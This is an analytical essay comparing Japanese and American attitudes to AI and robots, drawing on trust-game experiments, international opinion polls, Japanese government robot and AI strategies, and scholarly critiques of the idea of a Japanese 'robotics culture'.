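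The pandemic began between the two rounds of data collection, which could also have affected the results. When Karpus and colleagues ran the Trust Game again with Americans in 2020, the players still exploited the AI, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain the main result. But Americans became more cooperative in a related game called Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. They might also have become more cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but nobody repeated that game.

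### Guilt

After seeing the result, players rated six emotions from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very). Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. They were also more disappointed (1.1 compared with 0.1) and angrier (0.9 compared with 0.1). Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a person (1.5) than an AI, while Japanese players felt about equally guilty in both cases. None of these averages was high, and Japanese players who had exploited the AI still rated their happiness at 5.1.

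Karpus and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may exploit machines less because they would feel bad about it, but they call this speculation. LMU Munich's *Philosophy* (2025), a press release from Karpus's university, gives guilt as the researchers' explanation with fewer reservations. Exploitation matters for driverless taxis because a taxi that always gives way would be of little use if everyone cut in front of it. Karpus conjectures in the release that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before New York if people in Japan treat robots with the same respect as humans.

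The guilt explanation has some problems. Players rated their guilt after deciding, and the comparison covers only those who exploited their partner, so it leaves out anyone who cooperated to avoid feeling guilty. The ratings also don't match behaviour. The Japanese felt guiltier about exploiting an AI than the Americans did about exploiting a person, yet in the Trust Game they exploited the AI more often (44%) than Americans exploited people (25%). Researchers could test the explanation better by asking players beforehand how guilty they would feel, or by giving some of them an excuse for defecting and seeing whether exploitation rises more in Japan.

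### Other explanations

Animist habits might produce the guilt. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain, which would give them a reason not to cheat one. If this belief explains the guilt, Japanese players who attribute feelings to the AI should exploit it less than those who don't. The researchers asked about religiosity, which made no systematic difference, but they didn't ask about animism. They also cite a study in China in which people thought it more acceptable to mistreat an automated car than one with a human driver. This is some evidence against any explanation that relies on Buddhism in general.

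Another possibility is that people in Japan are more cautious with strangers, and so treat an anonymous person online little better than a program. In some earlier games, Americans trusted strangers more than Japanese players did. This could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma result, but it doesn't fit the Trust Game, where the second player takes no risk and Japanese second players were still 22 points more cooperative with the AI than Americans were. Researchers could test the explanation by adding a partner the player knows, such as a colleague. If caution is the reason, Japanese players should treat the colleague much better than a stranger or an AI. Researchers could also repeat the experiment in countries where people treat strangers much as they do in Japan. They could choose those countries using data such as those in *Homo cooperans* (2026), which covers a cooperation game with 101,123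 people in 125 countries.

Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people in Japan may worry more about their reputation even when the partner is a machine. If so, they should exploit the AI more when they are sure the researchers can't see their choices.

Players may also have had different ideas about who would get the AI's winnings. In fact nobody did, but the researchers did not tell them so. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, showed how much this can matter among Americans. Their participants chose between a selfish and a more generous division of money, and the share of generous choices depended on who benefited:

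| Who the partner was, and who got its money | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| A human, who kept it | 30% |
| A machine, with the money going to another participant | 24% |
| A machine, with the money going to its programmer | 24% |
| A machine, with no information about the money | 14% |
| A machine, with the money going to nobody | 9% |

Of the players who had no information, 42% said afterwards that nobody received the money, compared with 18% of people who just read the instructions and had nothing to gain. Some players seem to have believed this because it made it easier to be selfish.

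If Japanese players were more likely to imagine a programmer or company behind the AI, their apparent courtesy to the machine was really courtesy to people. Researchers could test this by telling players in both countries that nobody will receive the AI's winnings. If the Japanese then exploited the AI as often as the Americans did, beliefs about the money would explain the difference. If they still held back, they would seem to care about the machine itself. Beliefs about the money can't fully explain American behaviour, however. In one version of the 2020 Trust Game, Karpus and colleagues told Americans that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and they still exploited it.

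A newer experiment at the University of Osaka suggests that people in Japan do not simply extend human courtesy to machines. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had participants take turns making offers on how to divide 100 points, either with another person or with an AI agent based on a GPT language model. Participants offered the AI less than they offered people. When the AI's earnings might go to another participant, they became more willing to accept unfair offers from it but did not make it more generous offers. However, a low offer may be a bargaining tactic rather than a lack of consideration, and the experiment had no American comparison group.

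The American results may not be typical of Western countries either. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, ran one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas at a Spanish university and found that cooperation did not depend on whether the partner was human or artificial. People exploited the machine only when they played the same partner repeatedly. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), people cooperated 52% of the time with humans and 49% with AI, not a significant difference. The gap was larger in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), at 57% against 49%, and there participants did expect less cooperation from the AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, concludes that the effect of AI on cooperation depends on things like the structure of the game and the machine's position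 in the group. Japan's result in the Prisoner's Dilemma would not be unusual among these. Shinto is an unlikely explanation for the Spanish result, so it may not be needed to explain the Japanese one.

### Chatbots as company

Folk, Wu and Heine (2025), in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, studied whether people would enjoy talking to a chatbot. They first surveyed 675 students at a Canadian university. Relative to a warm conversation with a person, students of East Asian descent expected to enjoy one with a chatbot more than students of European descent did. Among the students of East Asian descent, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy it about a quarter of a standard deviation more than those born there, which suggests that upbringing matters.

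The second study compared 310 adults in Japan, 314 in China and 360 in the United States. The Japanese expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than the Americans did, although they expected to enjoy talking to friends and strangers less. They were more inclined to attribute human qualities to technology, which statistically accounted for part of the difference. They also scored higher than the Americans on animism, unlike the Japanese participants in Ikari and colleagues' survey.

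But the Japanese were no more relaxed than the Americans about other people's attachment to chatbots. Participants read a conversation after which one person reported a strong emotional connection to the other party, which was labelled a chatbot for some participants and a human for others. The chatbot label lowered approval and increased unease by similar amounts in both countries. The Japanese were more unnerved than the Americans whichever label they saw. Folk and colleagues found the most favourable attitudes in China, where social chatbots are more popular, and warn against treating Chinese and Japanese people as a single East Asian group. None of the participants talked to a chatbot, so the study measured only what they imagined it would be like.

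### From courtesy to fear

These results are evidence that people in Japan are less afraid of AI only if we add another premise, such as that people who treat machines well also believe they are safe. Karpus and colleagues did not ask about fear, and the premise is doubtful because people are often polite to those who frighten them. Someone who thinks a machine has feelings and intentions has reason to treat it kindly, but also to worry that it might resent its treatment. In *R.U.R.*, Helena wanted equality for the robots but still burned the instructions for making them.

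American exploitation of the AI could even be a sign of confidence. Someone who takes the whole $2.00 because a program has no feelings to hurt is not acting as if he expects revenge. The Americans also showed little hostility toward the AI. In another game, the Stag Hunt, a player who expected the partner to cooperate could leave it with nothing only by giving up half of his own winnings. Karpus and colleagues found that 80% of Americans cooperated with the AI, not significantly fewer than the 86% who cooperated with a person.

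The stakes were also tiny. The AI could cost a Japanese player at most ¥60, so even someone who feared AI in general had little reason to fear it in the experiment.

Karpus and colleagues also suggest that exploiting AI could make it more dangerous, because machines that learn from their dealings with people might cooperate less if people rarely cooperate with them. This would be true whether or not those people were afraid of AI.

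The missing premise is that people who cooperate with a machine are less afraid of losing control of AI. Researchers could test this cheaply by having the same people play the Trust Game and then answer questions about that fear. If those who cooperated were less afraid in both countries, Japanese players' cooperation with the machine would be some evidence that Japanese people are calm about AI. If cooperation and fear were unrelated, we would have to ask people about their fears directly.

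## Opinion polls on AI in Japan and the United States

When pollsters ask about AI directly, Americans report much more worry than people in Japan do. This supports the popular claim about American fear, but the polls give less support to the claim about Japanese enthusiasm. People in Japan are more excited about AI products than Americans are, but their expectations of what AI will do for people are among the lowest in the world.

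### Nervous, excited or neither

Ipsos, a market research company based in Paris, polls people in about thirty countries on AI each year. Among other things, it asks whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous and, separately, that such products make them excited. Ipsos (2026) found that 31% of people in Japan and 64% in the United States were nervous, while 47% in Japan and 33% in the United States were excited. Ipsos usually questions about 1,000 people in countries of this size, so the 33-point gap in nervousness is far too large to be due to chance.

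Because these are separate statements, people can agree with both or with neither:

| Country | Excited (%) | Nervous (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79 | 63 | 142 |
| Thailand | 77 | 61 | 138 |
| Malaysia | 71 | 53 | 124 |
| Singapore | 61 | 58 | 119 |
| New Zealand | 40 | 65 | 105 |
| Australia | 36 | 67 | 103 |
| United States | 33 | 64 | 97 |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | 78 |

If a country's two percentages add up to more than 100, some people must have agreed with both statements. At least 42% of Indians were therefore both excited and nervous. In Japan the sum is 78, so between 22% and 53% of people were neither.

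The survey's 2025 edition showed the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual report on AI, charts the answers to eight statements from that edition, including ones about understanding AI and trusting it. Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement on all eight. Part of this could reflect a general reluctance to agree with survey statements, but that would lower excitement as well as nervousness, so it cannot explain why Japan was more excited than the United States in 2026.

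The Japanese were more excited than Americans about AI products, but some of their other answers from 2026 were more pessimistic. Only 20% of people in Japan expected AI to improve people's health, the lowest share among the 32 countries. Among workers, 36% in Japan and 25% in the United States expected AI to replace their jobs.

These answers are compatible, since someone can enjoy an app that translates menus and still doubt that AI will make people healthier. People in Japan also live longer than almost anyone else, so they may see less room for improvement. But the low figure for health counts against the claim that people in Japan expect more good from AI than Americans do.

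### Concerned, excited or equally both

The Pew Research Center asks a different question. It asks how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel, and they have to choose between "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" and "equally concerned and excited". Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, reported the answers from 25 countries. Pew surveyed 5,023 Americans in June 2025 and 28,333 people in the other 24 countries between January and April. These are some of the results, with the median (the middle value when all 25 countries are put in order) for comparison:

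| Country | Mainly concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | Mainly excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 |
| Median of 25 countries | 34 | 42 | 16 |

Americans were again far more worried than the Japanese, but Japan looks fairly ordinary here. Its share of mainly excited people is the median among the countries polled, and all three of its figures are within two points of Germany's. Shinto and a childhood spent watching *Doraemon* can't explain the German figures, so they may not be needed to explain Japan's. The United States had the highest share of mainly concerned people, level with Italy and just ahead of Australia, Brazil and Greece. At least in this poll, the American level of worry needs more explanation than the Japanese level.

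Pew surveyed people in Japan by telephone, whereas nearly all the Americans answered online. Only 181 of the 5,023 Americans took part by phone, according to Pew Research Center's methodology for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). People may give milder answers to a live interviewer than online, which could have pushed some Japanese respondents towards the middle option. However, Pew also telephoned people in Canada, Italy and Greece, where between 45% and 50% were mainly concerned, so the telephone alone can't explain why the Japanese figure is so low.

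The two polls differ on whether excitement or worry about AI is more common in Japan. Excitement leads nervousness by 47% to 31% in the Ipsos poll, while concern leads excitement by 28% to 16% in the Pew poll. The wording may explain the difference. Ipsos asks about products and services, which people choose to use, while Pew asks about AI spreading through daily life, which they may not be able to avoid. People may also be readier to call themselves "concerned" than "nervous", because it is a milder word. Ipsos also polls online, where it probably reaches people who are more comfortable with technology. Neither poll is therefore strong evidence of whether Japan is positive about AI overall. The finding that Americans are more worried than Japanese people is much more reliable, because it appears in both polls.

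American opinion has changed little since. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults the same question, and 52% were mainly concerned, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were mainly excited. Each figure was within two points of the previous year's.

Pew then extended its international survey to 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that awareness of AI is growing, and that concern is growing in some places and is especially widespread in rich countries. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, the third-highest share in the survey.

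Five days after Pew's report, the polling company Gallup published a survey of 37 countries with a much more positive headline. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism about AI outweighed concern, although worry was high in Western countries. Reading only one of these reports could give a misleading impression of how the world feels about AI.

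A third international poll also found Americans unusually negative about AI. The British research company Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan. The balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse was most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany (GZERO Media, 2026). Japan was not among these five, though the poll included only eight advanced economies.

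### Extinction and loss of control

People who tell Ipsos that AI products make them nervous might be thinking of fraud, their jobs or the end of humanity. Pollsters can distinguish these fears only by asking about specific dangers.

The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* shortly before the government hosted an international summit on the subject in 2023. The polling company Deltapoll questioned adults online in nine countries between 9 and 13 October, including 1,137 in Japan and 1,126 in the United States. In nearly all nine countries, more than half were worried about humans losing control of AI, and more than half were worried about criminals or others using it for cyberattacks or to help design biological weapons.

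Deltapoll also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The wording closely follows a statement that many AI researchers and company heads had signed in May 2023. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. Japan and the United States fell within this range, so they were at most 16 points apart, about half the gap in nervousness that Ipsos found in 2026. No more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least three people in Japan agreed for every one who disagreed.

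This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in Japan find the thought of an AI catastrophe absurd or foreign. But the statement is easy to agree with, because a person who thinks extinction very unlikely could still want governments to guard against it. At least 31% of respondents in each country took neither side, and some of them had probably never thought about the question before Deltapoll asked it.

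On another question in the survey, the largest group of respondents in both Japan and the United States thought that AI had more risks than benefits. In South Korea and Singapore, the largest group thought the opposite.

Support for precautions was lower in Japan than in any other country Deltapoll polled. In Japan, 59% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety, compared with 76% in Britain and Singapore, and 51% supported a government-backed institute to carry out such tests, compared with 65% in Italy. People in Japan may have been less worried, or less inclined to agree with statements of any kind.

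The survey is three years old, and many people in Japan had never used a chatbot when they answered it. More recent figures on concern about human survival come from the United States. In a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). That figure includes people who are only somewhat concerned, some of whom rarely think about the subject.

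Quinnipiac asked Americans how they felt about a danger, while Deltapoll asked people what the world's priorities should be, so the difference between Quinnipiac's 73% and Deltapoll's 40–56% doesn't show that fear has risen sharply. To compare the two countries properly, a pollster would have to ask Quinnipiac's question in Japan. If about 30% of people there were concerned, that would be good evidence for the popular claim. If about 70% were, the calm that Ipsos and Pew found would extend only to the AI that people meet in daily life. It would also help to ask people in both countries whether they had heard the argument that AI might escape human control, and how likely they thought this was.

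Fear of an AI takeover evidently extends beyond the few subcultures in northern California to which the commenter whom Benzon quoted in 2022 had attributed it. Many people in the 15 countries Public First surveyed described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety, and nearly three-quarters of adults in the United States share the concern.

### Neither frightened nor hopeful

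In these polls, few people in Japan expect AI to improve people's health, yet most say AI products do not make them nervous. This is puzzling because fear is the obvious reason to expect little from a new technology.

*AI Pessimism in Japan*, an article published in March 2026 by the Tokyo-based Sasakawa Peace Foundation, offers three possible reasons for the low expectations: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in the authorities, and low use of AI combined with worries about its risks. The article relies mainly on the 2024 Ipsos poll of more than 23,000 adults, about 1,000 of them in Japan. Attitudes in Japan had already improved slightly since 2022.

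The article calls Japan strikingly pessimistic about AI, but this depends heavily on the comparison, which is mostly with China, South Korea and other Asian countries. The article acknowledges that Japanese answers resemble those in several Western countries. Americans would find much of the pessimism familiar, but they might find it strange that the Japanese are so rarely nervous about AI. A good explanation has to cover both the pessimism and the lack of nervousness.

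#### Economic gloom

People who are uncertain about their prospects tend to focus more on what they could lose than on what they could gain. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites surveys in which the Japanese are more pessimistic about the economic future than people elsewhere in Asia. It also cites the economist Masayuki Morikawa, who found that fear of losing work to AI was more common in Japan among younger workers, who have long careers ahead of them, and among those on non-standard contracts. Consistent with this, Persson and colleagues found a link between job anxiety and negative views of everyday AI.

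This could well explain why people in Japan expect few economic benefits. It explains their expectations about health less well, since a computer can spot tumours even when the job market is bad.

People in Japan are about half as nervous about AI as Americans, even though Japanese workers are more likely to think it will replace their jobs. This may be because losing a job to a machine is less frightening in Japan. A 62-year-old clerk in Osaka, for example, might expect AI to do her job in a few years and not mind, because she will have retired and her company can't find anyone to replace her. Pollsters could test this by asking people who expect AI to replace them whether they would be worse off.

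Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 25% of American workers told Ipsos that it would replace theirs. Many Americans apparently think AI will take other people's jobs. They may worry about what mass unemployment would do to the country even if they feel safe themselves.

#### Low trust in institutions

People who distrust governments and large companies may distrust AI because those institutions promote it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation notes that surveys consistently find low trust in business and government in Japan, particularly over introducing innovations to society. It compares AI with the My Number card, a national identity card that the government pushed despite persistent public criticism. Studies of online government services have similarly found that distrust of an institution can spread to its technology.

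Pew's 2025 survey gives this idea some support. Poushter and colleagues report that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. The countries at the extremes also fit this pattern. In India, 89% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 19% were mainly concerned about AI, while in Greece the figures were 22% and 47%. Causation could run the other way, since people who like AI may see less need for strict regulators and so be easier to satisfy.

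However, this explanation does not fit Japan. If distrust makes people wary of AI, and the Japanese are unusually distrustful, more of them should be mainly concerned, but Japan's share was below the median. Low trust better explains American attitudes. Only 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, while 47% did not, and Americans were among the most worried. Republicans and those who leaned towards them (54%) were more trusting than Democrats (36%), perhaps because a Republican was president.

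Distrust of the government might explain why support for a government-backed AI safety institute was lowest in Japan. It doesn't explain the responses on testing by independent experts as well, since such testing should appeal to people who don't trust the government. Still, the foundation cites an April 2023 poll by the news agency Kyodo in which nearly 70% of respondents in Japan favoured stricter regulation of AI development.

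#### Low use

People in Japan use AI less than people in many other rich countries. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, about 19% of Japanese employees used it at work, compared with 30% to 55% in other countries with comparable data. In government figures from 2024, 40% of people said one reason they did not use generative AI was that it was not necessary in their lives, and slightly more said they did not know how to use it.

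Generative AI use has since become common among younger adults. *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family*, a poll published by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press in August 2026, found that 30.8% of respondents said they used generative AI such as ChatGPT and 67.8% did not. More than half of those under 40 used it, compared with 27.4% of those in their fifties and 21.9% of those in their sixties.

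Many people in Japan know about AI but don't use it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 53% of people in Japan had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share among the 25 countries surveyed. The American figure was 47%. Among Japanese adults under 35, the share was 77%.

The foundation suggests that people without experience of a technology can see it as less useful or riskier. It adds that pessimism may also put people off trying AI. But there is little sign that people reliably become optimistic about AI by using it. Ipsos warns companies that people who use AI do not necessarily trust it. In a February 2026 survey of Americans, reported in Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026), younger adults were more likely than older ones to expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, although they had heard more about it. In most of the countries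 that Pew surveyed in 2025, however, older people were more concerned than younger people.

Jiji's figures also suggest that groups who use AI at different rates can hold similar opinions about it. People in their forties were far more likely to use AI than people in their fifties (47.4% compared with 27.4%), but about 30% of both groups thought that more advanced AI would replace their friends and families. Jiji did not ask whether people would welcome this change, so the answers do not measure hope or fear. Still, one might expect this belief to depend on experience with chatbots.

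Low use is still a better explanation than the other two, because it can account for both low hopes and low nervousness. People who think AI is unnecessary in their lives may neither expect much from it nor worry about it. If this is right, people in Japan who don't use AI should be both less excited and less nervous than those who do, and both figures should rise as more people start using it. If non-users are less excited but more nervous, the foundation's original explanation, that unfamiliar things seem risky, would be better. Ipsos could check this by comparing the two groups in its own data.

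Even then, low use would explain only why feelings are weak, not why about half of people in Japan are excited about AI products when far fewer use them. Some may be thinking of driverless cars, or of the AI in a camera or rice cooker, which they would not call "generative AI".

### Why are Americans so worried?

The foundation's three explanations all concern Japan, but much of the gap between the countries comes from American pessimism about AI. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, which uses the same 2025 Pew data, finds that people in richer countries are more pessimistic about AI, and that other English-speaking countries are almost as pessimistic as the United States.

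Wealth doesn't explain the difference between Japan and the United States very well. Japan, Germany, Sweden and South Korea are all rich, and in each the share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was below the median for the countries polled. Greece and Brazil are poorer than all four, and the share there was nearly as high as in the United States.

The English language looks like a more promising explanation. In the Ipsos poll, Australians and New Zealanders gave almost the same answers as Americans, though their countries have different histories and no equivalent of Hollywood. In Pew's survey, 49% of Australians and 45% of Canadians were mainly concerned. Britain fits the pattern less well, at 39%, only a little above the median. Language may matter because most of the public argument about AI's dangers takes place in English, so people in Sydney can read the same warnings from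 AI researchers as people in Chicago. However, Singaporeans also read English, and 61% of them were excited.

Canada would be a good place to test whether the news affects how much people fear AI. French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians live under the same federal government and in much the same economy, but follow different news. If English speakers were much more worried about AI than French speakers with similar jobs and education, the news would be a likely cause. Some of Americans' fear might then come from what they have read about AI in the last few years, and less of it from slavery, Genesis or *The Terminator*.

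## Japanese government plans for life with robots, and their results in nursing homes

Few people in Japan expect AI to improve health, but their government has raised hopes of nursing robots since 2007. Writers often cite the government's plans as a sign that Japan welcomes robots. The plans are good evidence of what officials hope for and which dangers they have considered, but weak evidence of how anyone else feels. Several target dates have passed, so we can also compare the plans with what happened.

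### The Inobe family

Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's Innovation 25 Strategy Council (2007) described how Japan might look in 2025. The minister in charge was Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The plan, Innovation 25, is best known for an illustrated story about a fictional family, the Inobes, named after *inobēshon*, the Japanese word for "innovation". In the story, a married couple live with their children, their elderly parents and a robot named Inobe-kun ("-kun" is an ending often added to boys' names).

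The robot mainly helps the mother with housework and looking after the family. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson criticised the story in *Looking Ahead by Going Back* (2018), an essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology. She thinks "renovation" would be a better word than "innovation", because Abe's government wanted to use new machines to restore an old kind of household. In her reading, officials assumed that women would be more willing to marry, have more children and live with elderly relatives if robots did the chores. She also links the plan to Japan's wariness of immigrants, since Inobe-kun does work that a family might otherwise pay a foreign carer to do.

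Robertson's reading fits the story in Innovation 25 better than the rest of the plan. The council wanted foreign-born people to be able to choose and change jobs freely, and hoped many more foreigners would come to work in Japan. Robertson calls the plan a blueprint for the "robotization" of Japan, but the picture of 2025 in the official English summary mentions robots only once, in a phrase about nursing, and gives as much attention to cures for cancer and cars that clean the air.

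The full Japanese report lists 20 hoped-for inventions, with dates from a government survey of experts. The experts expected robots that help carers to bathe people without making them anxious to be in use by 2016, and a household robot that cleans and does the laundry to be common by 2023. Neither forecast came true. Japan's birth rate fell from about 1.3 children per woman in 2007 to 1.15 in 2024, but this is little evidence for or against the assumption that Robertson criticises, because the robots that were supposed to help never arrived.

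The council warned about ageing, climate change and foreign competition. It acknowledged that innovation can "create tension" in a society, but did not discuss machines that escape their owners' control.

### From care robots to "reliable AI"

Abe's second government adopted the New Robot Strategy in early 2015. The government aimed to create a ¥50 billion domestic market for care robots by 2020, and to end the risk of back injury for carers who lift people. In a 2013 government survey, 59.8% of people said they would want to use a robot when caring for someone, and 65.1% said they would want one when receiving care. The strategy also set a target of 80% for both figures by 2020.

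These figures give the popular claim some support. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 41% of Americans said they would want a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative. The questions were different, so the gap may be smaller or larger than it looks. But officials who wanted to raise the Japanese figures evidently did not think they could rely on an ancient fondness for robots. The dangers they discussed were mostly accidents, which they hoped to prevent with safety standards. They also proposed changes to the laws on roads, aviation and medical devices.

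In 2016 the government introduced Society 5.0, a plan for a society that connects sensors, AI and machines. *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics*, by Jecker and Nakazawa (2022), quotes its stages for care. Robots would first talk with people and help them walk, then understand what they want, and eventually serve as "family members in daily life". Officials also wrote of AI "exceeding the capabilities of humans" and feeding its results back into the physical world. They described this as a benefit, whereas many American writers on AI risk would ask who stays in charge. A later research programme, Moonshot, funds robots that learn by themselves, grow in intelligence and match or exceed human physical abilities. It also aims for people to feel comfortable with them.

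According to IEEE RAS's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World*, Japan's parliament passed a law in 2020 that lets "super cities", currently Osaka and Tsukuba, experiment with AI-driven robots in public spaces by bypassing certain rules that keep them out.

The government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019) are more cautious. They include privacy, security, fairness and transparency, and warn against a society that depends too much on AI or uses it to control how people behave. They also describe AI as a tool, a word that writers comparing the two countries usually reserve for the American view of robots.

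The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 set up a headquarters under the prime minister to encourage the development and use of AI, and it contains no fines. The dangers it lists include crime, leaks of personal information and breaches of copyright, which it links to people using AI for bad purposes or in improper ways. Two months later, in *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies*, the science minister, Kiuchi (2025), told journalists that Japan aimed to become "the world's most AI-friendly country". He listed the risks as crime, leaks, cyberattacks, disinformation and effects on employment. All of these, except perhaps the effects on employment, start with a person misusing the system.

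In December 2025 the cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan under the new law. eWeek's *Japan Eyes Plan to Mass Produce Humanoid Robots By 2027* reports that the plan commits Japan to "create reliable AI" by balancing innovation with risk management. "Reliable" could mean that AI systems don't disobey their operators, or just as easily that chatbots get fewer facts wrong.

Japanese officials have thought about loss of control. In 2016 Takaichi, by then communications minister, proposed international guidelines for AI developers to her G7 counterparts. Controllability is one of nine principles in her ministry's 2017 draft, which advises developers to test systems in closed environments and to consider how people, or other trustworthy AI systems, could shut a system down or disconnect it from the network. In 2023 Japan chaired the G7 talks that produced a code of conduct for developers of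 advanced AI, which includes the risk of models copying themselves. Loss of control appears in technical guidance for developers but not in the law or the minister's list.

### The same years in Washington

American federal documents do not consistently express more fear than Japanese ones. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by a committee of President Obama's officials, discussed machines far more intelligent than people and concluded that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy.

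President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the government on certain powerful models, including ones that might evade human control through deception. Japan's 2025 law has no comparable requirement. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

His administration published *America's AI Action Plan* that July, a week before Kiuchi's briefing. The plan is at least as enthusiastic as anything in Innovation 25. It describes a race for global dominance and promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". It proposes removing regulations, building data centres faster and helping workers learn new skills.

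The Action Plan does cover one danger that Kiuchi left out. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why an advanced system behaved as it did, and proposes government research on how to understand and control such systems. The main reason it gives is military, since commanders need to be able to predict what their equipment will do. It also calls for the government to check whether models could help someone make biological weapons.

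American officials have written more directly about controlling AI than Japanese officials have in their best-known plans, but the difference is one of degree and varies by year. The official American view changed between 2016 and 2023 and again in 2025. Elections, AI companies' own warnings and competition with China are more likely causes of these changes than religion or childhood films, which change too slowly to explain them.

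### Is caution a Western value?

Jecker and Nakazawa argue that global guidance on AI ethics has a Western bias towards preventing harm, and that Japanese optimism could correct it.

Their evidence comes from a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of AI guidelines. Most of the documents endorsed five values:

- transparency
- justice
- avoiding harm
- responsibility
- privacy

Six other values appeared in only a minority of guidelines: doing good, freedom, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity. Jobin and colleagues called this a "negativity bias", because the common values are mostly about preventing something bad. Jecker and Nakazawa add that the common values match Western history, religion and films, while the rarer ones match Japan's. They recommend guidelines that combine both sets of values.

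Part of this is persuasive. Rule-makers who consider only the harm a lifting robot might do will overlook the carers who hurt their backs without one. Jecker and Nakazawa are also right that people from a few countries have written most of the guidelines presented as universal.

But they do not show that the bias is Western. To do that, they would need to sort the guidelines by country and check whether the Japanese ones put more weight on doing good. Japan's Social Principles contain the supposedly Western values of privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. Dignity, supposedly a Japanese value, is in the first article of Germany's constitution.

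They also take their examples of Japanese values largely from the Moonshot goals, a list of research the government wants to fund. People who seek or award research funding nearly always describe the benefits of the research. A fair comparison would set Moonshot beside American research programmes, and Japanese ethics guidelines beside American ones.

Some of Jecker and Nakazawa's own examples weaken the contrast further. In 2007, the year the Inobe family appeared, Bill Gates published an article called "A Robot in Every Home", which described machines that would fold laundry, mow lawns and hand out medicine. Jecker and Nakazawa point out that his robots are tools, whereas those in the Japanese plans are companions. Yet they also describe American soldiers in Iraq who gave medals to bomb-disposal robots and held funerals for them, though nobody had told these soldiers that robots have souls.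 One soldier reportedly ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

### How officials and companies made the image

Japanese government plans may have helped to create the impression of an old national feeling about robots, rather than simply expressing one. Selma Šabanović, who studies how people design and use social robots, made this argument in *Inventing Japan's "Robotics Culture"* (2014). She interviewed and observed robotics researchers, and found that they used Japanese culture to justify their work and to win acceptance for it.

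One of her cases is Paro, a robot seal for people in care, whose makers linked it with traditional crafts. In another, researchers had a humanoid called HRP-2 perform a Japanese folk dance to help preserve it. These links between robots and tradition are real, but engineers chose to create them. Visitors who see a robot perform a folk dance may conclude that robots have always belonged in Japan.

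Companies have also used fiction to promote robots. According to Jecker and Nakazawa, Sony introduced a companion robot in an episode of an *Astro Boy* series in 2003, Honda advertised rentals of its humanoid Asimo on Astro Boy's fictional birthday, and Toyota modelled another robot on the character. Jecker and Nakazawa see these efforts as a deliberate attempt to promote a positive story about robots. The advertising makes Astro Boy weaker evidence of how the public felt about robots beforehand.

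Robertson makes the most detailed case about the state in her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018). The University of Michigan's *Jennifer Robertson Publishes New Book on Robots, Gender, Family* summarises part of it as a critique of press releases and publicity videos that make robots look as agile as those in science fiction. In her essay, she explains that companies often speed up their footage, sometimes by ten to thirty times, and edit out the clumsy parts. Most of the robots were still prototypes that people encountered only in laboratories, showrooms and supervised trials.

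In 2010 officials gave the robot seal Paro its own household register, a document otherwise only for Japanese nationals, which listed its inventor as the father. Robertson calls this gimmicky but thinks it matters, because it shows that people in Japan make room for a robot by giving it a place in a family. American regulators had classified Paro as a medical device the year before. The two documents are poor evidence of a deep cultural contrast, because the register was publicity and the classification was a condition of selling Paro for medical use.

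Robertson sees the conservative robot household in the United States as well as in Japan. Advertisements for Jibo, the tabletop device that Castelo and Sarvary later used in their experiment, called it "the first family robot" and showed it in the home of a well-off white American couple with children. She argues that robots in both countries reflect the values of the governments and companies that pay for them.

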